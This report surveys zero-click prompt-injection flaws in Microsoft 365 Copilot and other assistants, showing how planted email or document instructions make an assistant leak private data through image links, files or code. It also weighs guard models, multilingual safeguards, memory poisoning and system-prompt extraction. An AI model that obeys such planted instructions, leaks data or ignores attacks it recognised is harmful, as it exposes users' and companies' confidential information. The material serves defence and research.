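Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team later found three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026. All three attacks began with an unread email that Copilot might retrieve while answering an ordinary work question (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Depending on the flaw, the data left through an image link, a document that Copilot created or Copilot's code environment. In tests of the document flaw, data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the document (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*).

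The table gives the remaining details. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Flaw | Data within reach | What the user had to do | Fixed | Real attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Anything in the text Copilot was working from | Nothing beyond normal use | By 11 June 2025 | None known |
| SearchLeak | Emails, login codes, meeting details, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Click a link | By 15 June 2026 | None known at disclosure |
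| ChatMate | The user's Microsoft 365 data | Ask about a malicious document | – | – |
| CoSnitch | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and calendar, plus chat history and memory | Click a link | 18 August 2026 | None known |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Confidential data the user had permission to see | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None known |

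The evidence on whether attackers have exploited these flaws varies in quality. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports no active exploitation of SearchLeak when it became public. For EchoLeak, the statement about exploitation comes from a news item that TechYes' *Security researchers found a zero click vulnerability in microsoft 365 copilot* reposted. For CoSnitch and ReLeak, it comes from the companies that found the flaws.

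### Untrusted content, private data and a way out

All five reports fit a pattern that the software developer Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An assistant is at risk if it has access to private data, takes in text from an attacker and can send data out.

In these cases, the attacker's text arrived in an email, a link or a document. Copilot could reach the private data because it works with the permissions of the person using it. An attacker who controlled the assistant could use the victim's access without knowing the victim's password. Data could leak without any failure in the permissions, as with the recruiter whose assistant read a CV with hidden instructions.

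The risk of leaks grows as assistants gain abilities. Between EchoLeak and ReLeak, Microsoft changed its defences but also gave Copilot new abilities. Two of the three ReLeak flaws used its ability to create files or run code. A company that tested its assistant before those features arrived would have had no reason to look for these two flaws.

Willison's pattern describes attacks by outsiders, but employees can also cause leaks. If Dana persuades the assistant to tell her what her manager earns, the data has reached someone who shouldn't have it, without a malicious email or a hidden way to send data out. A red team that tests only for the three conditions would therefore miss a large part of what a workplace assistant can leak.

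### How an image link can carry data out

A web page usually contains only the address of each picture, and the browser requests the picture from that address when it displays the page. The request includes the full address, so whoever runs the server receives any text in it. If an attacker's instructions lead an assistant to put a salary in a picture's address, the browser will send the salary to the server when it tries to display the picture, even if the user clicks nothing and the picture doesn't exist.

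Even a model that can't process images could leak data this way, because it only has to write an address. In the experiments where an instruction arrived inside an image, the model had to read the picture. Checking the pictures that users upload would not prevent this kind of leak.

Microsoft limited which servers Copilot's pages could load pictures from, but the limit allowed its own search engine, Bing. In SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws, data leaked through Bing. Antipov points out that SearchLeak needed a click and the ReLeak flaw did not. Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak by 15 June 2026, and Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Either the June repair did not fully block the route through Bing, or a later change reopened it. A retest that only repeated the original attack might not have found the ReLeak flaw.

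Image links also make leak tests harder to score. In SearchLeak, the safeguard neutralised the image link in the finished answer, but only after the browser had sent its request. A scoring program that searched the finished answer for a planted secret could miss that leak or record it as a success for the safeguard. To detect it, testers also have to examine requests from the browser and the company's servers. For the ReLeak document flaw, they would have to keep monitoring after the conversation ended.

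### Whether language or image input was decisive

As far as the published accounts show, neither other languages nor images were decisive in any of the seven flaws. Varonis and Lahav illustrate their attacks in English. In SearchLeak and one ReLeak flaw, images served only as a way to get data out.

Many of these flaws were ordinary software behaviour that doesn't depend on language. A link that runs as a request works the same way whether its text is in English or Khmer, and a code environment that lets data out does so in any language. Language could still affect whether the model followed the attacker's text and whether a detector recognised it as an attack. According to Faisal, Microsoft's protection against injected instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Once an attack in English got past it, the researchers had no need to try another language.

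These reports probably lack a low-resource-language case mainly because finders need only one working attack to report a flaw. They can stop at the first success, as the Nevan agent did when it tested system prompts. If they start in English and it works, the report won't show whether Swahili would have worked better.

Researchers may also have rarely tested other languages. Those who found the disclosed flaws don't publish how many languages they tried, and a security researcher who writes in English may never test a request in Lao. Some flaws may also have involved other languages without this being made public. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) list Copilot disclosure flaws with severity scores of 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. Each flaw's public summary is a single sentence stating that an attacker could inject commands and obtain information over a network. Neither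 summary identifies the data or describes the input, so the role of language is unknown.

None of the seven flaws depended on language, but seven are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if they were a random sample of all leak flaws, the true share that depend on language could be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. The sample is far from random, because three of the flaws came from one team's project and all seven concern one vendor.

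Although English was enough for these attacks, other languages may still pose a risk. If Microsoft responded by training its detector on English attacks, the same instructions in Swahili might still get through. Blocking the route by which the data left would stop the leak whatever language the attacker used. The public accounts don't describe the repairs in enough detail to tell which approach Microsoft took in each case. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes, for example, that nobody outside Microsoft knows how it fixed CoSnitch.

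### Similar flaws in other products

Many of these cases involve Microsoft, but that doesn't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. A widely used assistant with access to a company's email and files is an obvious target for researchers. Willison wrote that he had seen the same kind of attack as EchoLeak in "a dozen different products already".

Varonis has also reported RovoBlast, a flaw that could make Atlassian's AI assistant leak data after one click. Atlassian makes the project-tracking software Jira and the document-sharing software Confluence, and its assistant can also reach Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack. A flaw in another vendor's assistant may therefore expose a company's Slack messages, even if Slack's own software works correctly. Similarly, CoSnitch could have made a Microsoft assistant disclose email held by Google. To estimate what a flaw could expose,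 testers need to list everything the assistant is connected to.

Varonis reported an earlier one-click flaw, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the user's name, location and details from past chats, and that the attack continued after the user closed the chat. The security blog HackingPassion lists several ChatGPT flaws from 2025, including seven that the security company Tenable found.

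A flaw in other software can also leak data through an assistant. In March 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Excel that let code hidden in a spreadsheet run without a click. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) warns that such code could use Copilot to disclose data. Better refusal training in any language would not have fixed this flaw, because it was in how Excel handled code.

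### Files shared too widely

A file shared too widely can leak without an attacker or a flaw in the product, as with the redundancy plan in the earlier example. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that the company had "seen many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access to it. He did not say how many or name the companies involved.

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. The usual causes are sites open to the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years.

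Oversharing makes it unclear who is entitled to a file. The folder's settings allow the employee to read the redundancy plan, although the people who wrote it didn't want her to. Copilot follows the settings, so Microsoft can correctly say that it showed her only what she had permission to see, but her employer can reasonably call the result a leak. Because the product worked as designed, such a leak wouldn't normally receive a CVE identifier, and the company has little reason to publicise it, so this most ordinary kind of leak may be the least visible in public reports.

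In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential, despite company policies meant to prevent it. The emails were in the users' own sent and draft folders, so the summaries went to people who already had the originals and did not by themselves leak information to anyone unauthorised. A leak would occur if a user pasted a summary into a message to the wrong person, or if Copilot followed an attacker's instructions to send it elsewhere.

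Oversharing also makes attacks like SearchLeak more dangerous, because an attacker can reach a file through anyone who has permission to open it. Suppose a redundancy plan is open only to ten people in the personnel department, and each person who receives a malicious link has a 1% chance of clicking on it. An attacker who sends the link to all ten has about a 10% chance of getting at least one click. If the plan is open to 500 employees and the attacker sends the link to all of them, the chance is over 99%, even though the flaw in the assistant is the same.

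### What case reports cannot show

A case report proves that a leak was possible, usually on an account the researchers controlled. It doesn't show how many companies lost data or how often the attack would succeed, so its results can't be compared with the attack success rates from the experiments on language and images.

Severity scores measure how serious a flaw would be if someone exploited it, not how often it has leaked data, and scores for the same flaw can differ. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Antipov reports that the score for one of the ReLeak flaws rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. The STAR Labs page for the flaw from March 2026 includes an estimated probability of exploitation within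 30 days of about 0.65%, but this doesn't measure actual leaks either.

The lack of known attacks also doesn't show that none happened. Varonis writes that the request that carried data out in CoSnitch looked like the assistant's ordinary web requests, and that the change to the assistant's memory left nothing that security tools would flag. A company could therefore have lost data without noticing. The researchers who found the flaws also can't see everything that happens on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft may know more, but the statement that ReLeak had no known victims came from Cato.

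Anyone else who found the flaws could have exploited them until Microsoft repaired them. Microsoft repaired CoSnitch about eight months after Varonis reported it, and repaired ReLeak in four to sixteen weeks, depending on the flaw and the date of the report. The flaws may have existed for some time before the researchers noticed them.

The number of published flaws depends partly on how hard people look for them. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to write tests, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. If easier searching leads to more reports in 2027, that won't necessarily mean assistants have become less safe. A lack of reports about a smaller vendor's assistant, or one a company built for itself, may mean only that no outsider has tested it.

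Most of the companies that found these flaws also sell protection. Cato sells AI security and red-teaming services, Varonis invites readers of its reports to book a demonstration, and Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026 to monitor companies' AI agents. This gives them reason to choose famous products, give flaws memorable names and stress the worst outcome. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and all three ReLeak flaws, which is good evidence that these flaws were real. But a security company gains little from publishing a test in which an assistant leaked nothing, so public reports contain many more failures than successful defences.

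## Which safeguards hold across languages and input types

Researchers and vendors have tested many of the safeguards a company could add, although reports of flaws in deployed products seldom measure how well a fix works. Some safeguards are ordinary software and work the same way in every language. Others are models that screen requests or answers, and most of these do worse outside English. Nearly all tests of these models use harmful content, so they give only indirect evidence of how well a safeguard would prevent leaks.

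### Limits outside the model

If the assistant's search is restricted to the files Dana may open, asking in Khmer or through a photo can't give her access to any others, because the search checks her account permissions regardless of how she asks.

A system prompt can't leak a secret it doesn't contain. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested how well models protect the secrets that developers put there. The researchers wrote 80 system prompts containing details such as access keys, and kept the 46 that all seven models refused to reveal when asked directly. When they asked for the same content in another form, the most effective kind of request succeeded more than 70% of the time.

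The models tested were small or older, and a fragment or paraphrase counted as a leak. Rewording the system prompts with the help of a reasoning model made them considerably harder to extract. Passwords can be stored outside the prompt, so protecting them doesn't require rewording it. Confidential rules are harder to move out of the prompt because the assistant may need them to answer. A company can sometimes put such a rule in a separate program that returns only the result, such as the redundancy pay due to the person asking.

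As the Copilot flaws showed, access rights don't stop an outsider's planted instructions, because the assistant follows those instructions with a legitimate user's rights. A company therefore also has to limit what the assistant can do and where it can send data. For example, it might let the assistant draft emails but not send them, or block connections to servers that aren't on an approved list. The list works equally well whether the planted instruction was in English, Swahili or a picture.

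These limits can block or slow legitimate work. A ban on outside email also stops messages to suppliers, and asking staff to approve every message takes time. The limits can also fail if the software applies them incorrectly. In the Singapore exercise, IMDA had given its file assistant a list of permitted commands, folder restrictions and a filter for forbidden words, but such errors still left a way around them.

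Such a limit belongs in software outside the conversation, as IMDA's vending machine shows. IMDA points out that the sales software should have set the price, rather than the conversation with the assistant. That software would have blocked an underpriced sale in Chinese as well as in English.

A list of approved addresses would not stop an assistant from putting Tomas's diagnosis in an email to his own team. The assistant is allowed to read his record and email the team, so only a check of the message's content could catch the leak.

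### Output filters

Filters that look for fixed formats can work well across languages but miss names and addresses, as Li and colleagues found in their document audit.

Commercial filters cover fewer languages than many companies use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists 17 languages for its personal data filter in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. They include Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese but not Swahili, Khmer, Thai or Malay. The filter that blocks chosen words supports only English, French and Spanish. AWS warns that its guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. The personal data filter may still recognize the pattern of an email address in a Swahili answer, but a company would have to test that.

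A filter can also compare each answer with the text it protects. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that suppress answers overlapping a hidden system prompt. A comparison of exact words would miss a translated copy. AWS says it has added a check for answers that disclose system prompts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025).

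A filter can catch paraphrases only if it uses a model that understands the text. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that looks for confidential material in prompts to coding assistants. The evaluation used 2,000 invented prompts, 34% of them in Korean. Adding a rule that listed the words Korean documents use to mark restricted material helped most, so the model's general knowledge of Korean had not been enough. Block rates, which included prompts marked for review, ranged from 64.1% to 96.5% depending on the model used.

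Guard models, which label requests and answers as safe or harmful, can also rely too much on the question when judging an answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested such models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One popular guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, misjudged over 99% of cases where a harmless question received a harmful answer, often labelling both as safe. Many leaks have this form. For example, an ordinary question about shift cover can produce an answer containing a diagnosis.

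### Input judges

Tasawong and colleagues tested how well guards judge requests, using 600 requests from English safety tests that they translated by machine and had native speakers correct. They scored each guard by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags. The score summarises both across every setting of the guard's strictness. A perfect guard scores 100, and random guessing would score about 50 here because roughly half the requests are harmful.

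| Guard | English | Average of seven Southeast Asian languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| LakeraGuard | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 |

The average drop across all guards was 5.7 points, and Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. Some commercial services return only coarse grades such as "low" or "high", which may reduce their scores, so comparing languages within a row is safer than comparing rows. The benchmark leaves out Khmer and Lao because the team couldn't find qualified annotators.

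A guard may perform worse in a company than these scores indicate, because the company has to choose one level of strictness. Two of the guards worked best when they blocked anything they rated at least 10% likely to be harmful, but the usual cut-off is 50%. Adjusting the cut-off may therefore be an easy way to improve a guard, if the company has test requests in each language.

Guards scored about 36 points lower on requests for content that was harmful only in light of local customs than on general requests, in both English and the regional languages. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since fewer of these requests counted as harmful, which would lower the score for random guessing too. But the drop also suggests that guards can fail because they lack local knowledge, even when they can process the language. A judge for a staff assistant has a similar problem if it has no information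 about who may see salaries.

Training on regional material narrows the gap. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated about 870,000 examples per language on local topics rather than translating English ones. Their largest guard scored 95.9 in English and 93.6 in the regional languages on general requests. Native speakers rated 79.5% of a sample of the training examples as high quality and 8.2% as poor, and most of the poor ones were in Burmese. The same team built both the guard and the benchmark, which again didn't cover Khmer or Lao.

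Other tests also show that English results overstate protection. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that existing guards block less effectively in nine Southeast Asian languages, and *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that every family of guards it tested on African material scored highest in English. Benchmark errors can also distort scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English benchmark had labelled many harmless requests as harmful, so a guard loses points for correctly allowing them.

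*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) argues that a safety benchmark for Bangla should cover privacy as well as harmful content, which would make its results more useful to companies worried about leaks.

### Which languages vendors support

Vendors' documentation shows where a company most needs its own tests. AWS separates the languages it has both tuned and tested a safeguard for from those it has only tested. Microsoft's equivalent for detecting attacks, Prompt Shields, checks both users' messages and documents. As of July 2025, Microsoft's documentation page for it, *Prompt Shields*, listed eight languages used for training and testing, and Microsoft warned there that quality might vary in others.

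| Language | AWS, attacks on the prompt (Standard tier) | AWS, personal data | Microsoft Prompt Shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | Trained and tested |
| Korean | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | Not listed |
| Malay | Tested | Not listed | Not listed |
| Khmer | Tested | Not listed | Not listed |
| Swahili | Tested | Not listed | Not listed |
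| Lao | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The last row matters because AWS has tuned the safeguard for Hindi in its usual script. A company could see Hindi on the list and assume that the safeguard also covers the way its staff type Hindi.

The older Classic tier of AWS's guardrails detects attacks only in English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier covers far more languages, but AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* notes that this tier uses cross-Region inference, so AWS may process a request in a different region from the one where it arrived. That could be a problem for a company that must keep personnel data in one country.

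### False alarms and delay

A judge that also reads documents and web pages has to distinguish planted instructions from ordinary ones, such as "click here to continue". *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of web pages that were identical except for a planted instruction. GPT-6 Astra was the best general model on text, but it wrongly flagged about 14–15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4–5% but missed more attacks. The paper's own small detector, trained on similar pairs, wrongly flagged 1.4–7.4%, depending on the page format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the leading models.

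False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 pages and ten contain planted instructions. At the error rates for ordinary web code, GPT-6 Astra would catch nearly all ten but flag about 1,430 clean pages. The small detector would flag about 135 clean ones. Its advantage may shrink on a company's own documents, since it was trained on the same kind of data as the test used.

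About nine in ten of the planted instructions were in English, and many of those were on pages in other languages. Most came from real websites, so attackers evidently often write in English whatever the language of the page. But the team found the instructions with a classifier and a list of text patterns, which may have missed some in other languages. The collection contains none in Swahili, Khmer or Lao, so its results don't measure detection in those languages.

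The study also supports using a separate judge, which can block a page before the assistant starts work. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction while doing a task, the same model had flagged the instruction when asked only to look for attacks. A company therefore can't assume that an assistant will ignore an attack it can recognise.

Good results on known attacks don't guarantee protection against new ones. The original attack instructions succeeded against seven agents in at most 4% of tasks. When software revised them after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, they succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2.

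Judges that read one message at a time can also miss an attack spread over a conversation. Nayan and colleagues built a judge that scores each message and then looks for groups of similar messages in the same session. In their multi-turn tests, it caught every attempt to extract a system prompt. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries and added an average delay of 33 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice. But it doesn't inspect documents or tool results, so it would miss an instruction in a CV. It also relies on small language models trained mainly on English, so these results may not hold for questions in Thai.

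### Translating before checking

A company can translate each request into English and pass it to an English judge, so it maintains one judge instead of one per language. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports detecting more than 96% of attacks this way in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. All five are widely spoken, so the result doesn't show that the method works in less widely spoken languages such as Khmer. The paper's accuracy figures also need caution because it reports 24,144 correct results out of 24,145, which implies one error, but also reports eight errors.

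In the audit by Li and colleagues, the judge missed more Arabic and Swahili requests when they were translated back into English, possibly because an earlier translation had already garbled them. Tasawong and colleagues warn that machine translation is poor for many Southeast Asian languages. Translation can also remove the slang or polite phrasing that shows what someone is really asking for.

Checking both the original request and its translation, and blocking the request if either looks suspicious, should miss fewer attacks than checking only one, but it would also block more legitimate questions. If each check wrongly flags 3% of harmless requests, independently of the other, together they flag 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%.

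### Words inside images

Translating a prompt doesn't help if the judge never receives the words, which can happen when they are in an image. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes Prompt Shields as scanning text. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for harmful text and images and lists prompt attacks among their categories. It doesn't make clear whether the filter would read an instruction written in a photo, so a company would have to test this.

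One remedy is to extract the words with text recognition and send them to the text judge. The judge's language limits then apply to images too, and recognition errors may hide part of an instruction. The other is a judge that reads the image itself. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a detector trained on screenshots wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages. It scored 93.3 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

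F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

General models did worse, and their results on text poorly predicted their results on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell only from 83.2 on its best text format to 78.7 on screenshots, while GPT-5.4 nano fell from 78.4 to 37.5.

Few tests combine images with languages other than English. The image safety benchmarks that Tasawong and colleagues used for their regional guard were all in English. Derner and Batistič's results for languages such as Slovenian suggest that English benchmarks may miss the worst failures.

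### Warnings and safety training

A developer can also add a warning to the answering model's system prompt. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested two such warnings against documents designed to plant false notes in an assistant's memory. It used ten documents in each of 20 languages other than English, but the planted text was in English. A simple warning barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved the planted note in 86.5% or 94% of cases, depending on the version of the attack. A warning optimised by software cut this to 4.5% or less. With the same optimised warning, Kimi K2.6 still saved the note in 55.5% of cases under the stronger attack. The wording of a warning can therefore help a great deal, but a company has to test it on the model it uses.

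Safety training changes the model itself. The simplest way to extend it to other languages is to translate English training examples, but this can leave out the languages that need it most. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites a finding that such training often helps well-resourced languages more. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using the model's behaviour in English as the target for other languages.

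They start with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and measure how strongly the model favours the safe one:

gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was 1.58 in English, where attacks succeeded on 9% of requests, and 0.05 in Swahili, where they succeeded on 57%. The method, also called MPO, trains the model until the gap in each language approaches the English gap. A second part of the training penalises changes to how the model represents English requests. The team used only 100 examples, machine-translated into six languages.

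The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against the same model in a separate test. DPO is a common training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and here it used the same data.

| Language | Before training | After DPO | After MPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
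| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

DPO had almost no effect on successful attacks in Swahili, while MPO cut them by more than two-thirds. The improvement was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, which started out safer. In Bengali, for example, its rate of successful attacks fell from 20.3% to 16.5%. Both models' scores on tests of conversation, knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same or rose slightly, but those tests don't show whether the models began refusing more harmless requests. An earlier study of multilingual safety training, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), found a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

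A company that can't retrain its model could use a safety prompt optimised for several languages at once. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts improved resistance to jailbreaks, to some degree even in languages left out of the training.

None of this training taught a model which users may see which records. The model would need examples in each language where the same request is proper from a payroll clerk but improper from a supervisor.

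### IMDA's recommended fixes

After its exercise, IMDA recommended six fixes, which it calls "possible mitigations", but it reports no before-and-after test of any of them. The exercise could have allowed a rough comparison of applications with and without safeguards, but IMDA published success rates by class of attack, not by application.

The best-supported fix is to have separate software approve each action before the assistant carries it out. The case for this fix rests on how software works rather than on the contest's results, and the fix works in any language if the approval rules are right. IMDA also suggests removing text that resembles a command from users' messages, but this is weaker because it works only for forms of commands that the developer has anticipated.

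IMDA's proposed output filters would combine pattern matching with a check on meaning. GPT101's keyword filter and monitoring model failed to stop a leak in Khmer. IMDA's version would also detect partial and paraphrased disclosures and adapt to new failures in each language, but nobody has shown how much protection this would add.

IMDA recommends training input judges on slang and informal speech in each language and having them read the whole conversation. Results from the regional guard support the first recommendation for harmful content, and results from the judge built by Nayan and colleagues support the second for system prompts. Neither was tested on questions about staff records. IMDA also advises developers to mark the boundary between their instructions and the user's text. The mixed results in *Hidden in Memory* suggest that the benefit of such measures depends on the model.

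The most expensive recommendation is to tune the model separately for each language with material written by native speakers, rather than rely on behaviour learned in English. MPO is evidence that this isn't always necessary, since it made large gains by copying English behaviour with a few machine-translated examples. Native material probably matters more when the harm depends on local customs or indirect phrasing, which translated English examples rarely contain. Companies that rent a model often can't retrain it this thoroughly, but they can follow IMDA's related advice to have native speakers attack the assistant in every language it supports.

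IMDA's remaining fix, running the same test repeatedly, finds leaks but doesn't prevent them. It is still the cheapest of the six to adopt, and a company needs it to check whether the others work.
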